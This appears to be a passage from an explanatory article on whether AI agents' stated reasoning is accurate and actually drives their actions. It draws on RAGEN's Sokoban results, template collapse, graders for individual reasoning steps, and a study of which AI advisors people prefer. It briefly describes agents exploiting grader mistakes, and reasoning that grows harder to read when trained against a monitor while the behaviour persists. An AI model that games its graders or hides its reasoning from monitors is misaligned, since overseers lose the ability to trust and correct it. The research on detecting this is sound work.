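An agent's text can also be wrong about its situation. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained language models on several games, including the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. In one example, an agent took three turns to solve a puzzle with one box and a target at the top right.

| Turn | Position of the box | Stated reasoning | Moves | Result |
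|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Directly above the player | The player has reached the target and should push it to the right | Right, right, up | A wall blocks the first two moves, and the third pushes the box next to the target |
| 2 | Directly above the player | The box is on the left | Left, left, up | The player ends up to the left of the box |
| 3 | To the right of the player | The box is on the right | Right, right, up | The second move pushes the box onto the target |

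In the first turn, the player was not at the target, and players can't push targets in Sokoban. The second turn's description gives the wrong position for the box. Only the third description is accurate.

The text may still be a faithful record of bad reasoning, since the agent may have acted on a mistaken reading of the board. The first move in each turn does match the direction in the text. Changing "left" to "right" in the second turn and letting the agent choose again would show whether its moves depended on that word.

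The training reward didn't distinguish between these possibilities. The agent lost 0.3 in each of the first two turns and gained 1.0 in the third, for a total of 0.4. GRPO, one of the training methods in the study, compares this total with those of other attempts at the same puzzle:

advantage = (total reward − average total) / standard deviation of the totals

Training then applies the resulting advantage to every word the agent wrote in that attempt. Suppose three other attempts fail and each earn −0.9. The successful attempt has an advantage of about 1.73, so training makes all of its text more likely, including the claim that the box is on the left. A failed attempt has an advantage of −0.58, so even if it described the board perfectly, training makes that description less likely.

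If accurate descriptions led to success more often, this would even out over many attempts. But reasoning made little difference in Sokoban, where agents trained with it solved 21.5 percent of puzzles and agents trained without it solved 20.7 percent. During training, the average length of the reasoning also fell from 307 to 90 words or word fragments.

### Reasoning that ignores the situation

Reasoning can also turn into a template that has little to do with the input. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, call this template collapse. The usual check, which measures how much the text varies between attempts at the same prompt, can miss it because an agent can phrase the same empty template in many ways. They separate the two kinds of variety with an identity from information theory:

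H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

Here X is the input and Z is the reasoning. H(Z) measures how much the reasoning varies across all inputs, and H(Z | X) measures how much it varies for a single input. The mutual information, I(X; Z), measures how much the reasoning reveals about the input.

To estimate it, the researchers calculate how likely the model would be to write each piece of reasoning in response to each prompt in a batch. If the reasoning responds to the situation, it should usually be most likely under the prompt that produced it. With 64 prompts, reasoning that was entirely a template would match its own prompt only 1.56 percent of the time, the rate expected by chance.

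One measure of how much an agent's reasoning depends on its input had a correlation of 0.39 with final performance, while measures of how varied the reasoning was had slightly negative correlations. Reasoning that is the same for every input can't help the agent choose the right action for a particular one. But the measure doesn't capture whether the reasoning is true. An agent that always swapped "left" and "right" when describing where a box was would still score well.

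### What grading each step can fix

The RAGEN study suggests giving agents more detailed rewards, such as credit for partly correct work. In Sokoban, a program could compare each statement with the board and penalise "the box is on the left" when the box is above. This would stop a lucky success from reinforcing a false description. The study penalised agents only for leaving out the required reasoning format, which encourages them to write something but not to make it accurate.

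Outside simple games, another model usually has to do the grading. *GRACE* (2026) tested how well models find reasoning steps that don't follow faithfully from a given source text. The best of nine models averaged 81.5 for finding faulty steps and 72.1 for identifying the type of error. An agent trained with such a grader could learn to exploit its mistakes.

Even a perfect grader of each statement couldn't tell whether the agent acts on the reasons it gives, which is the main problem. Imagine a Pong agent that follows the opponent's paddle but writes "The ball is above me, so I should move up." In ordinary play, the statement is nearly always true and the move is correct, so nearly every step would pass. To show that the agent doesn't use the reason it gives, we would have to put the ball and the opponent's paddle at different heights and see which one it follows, or change the sentence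 and see whether the move changes.

Penalising suspicious reasoning also risks making the reasoning harder to interpret while the behaviour continues. Dhoot and colleagues cite earlier work in which training against a monitor could have this effect. Researchers also have no definitive measure of faithfulness to train for. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) notes that the existing measures are only proxies because a model's underlying reasoning is unknown.

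### Which advisor people choose

People who ask an AI for advice can't run these tests, but they can still judge the reasons it gives. Park and colleagues measured how the reasons given by AI advisors affect people's preferences. They scripted the advice, so the study doesn't show what drove a model.

The 121 participants completed a questionnaire about their values. They then read eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three advisors, and chose which advisor they would ask about a similar decision. One advisor matched both the decision that the participant's values favoured and the reasons behind it, and received 31 percent of choices. An advisor that matched only the decision received 29 percent, and one that gave matching reasons for the opposite decision received 40 percent.

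Park and colleagues suggest that people may want advice that offers an alternative based on values they share. But the researchers inferred each participant's favoured decision from the questionnaire. Someone who values family highly might still want to take the promotion, and would then welcome the "opposite" advice.

Participants then considered the same advisors for new tasks, without seeing how the advisors would handle them. The fully aligned advisor gained 12.9 percentage points relative to the advisor that shared only participants' reasons. This removed the earlier preference for shared reasons, but the fully aligned advisor's 6-point lead could be due to chance.

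Participants could also refuse all three advisors. They did so in 12 percent of choices about whom to consult, 27 percent about who could draft a message for them to review, and 38 percent about who could act on their behalf. The drafting tasks differed, but the consulting and acting choices involved the same six situations, such as responding to an apology or screening job candidates. The rise from 12 to 38 percent is therefore good evidence that people who would take an AI's advice on a task may still not want it to act alone, at least in hypothetical choices.
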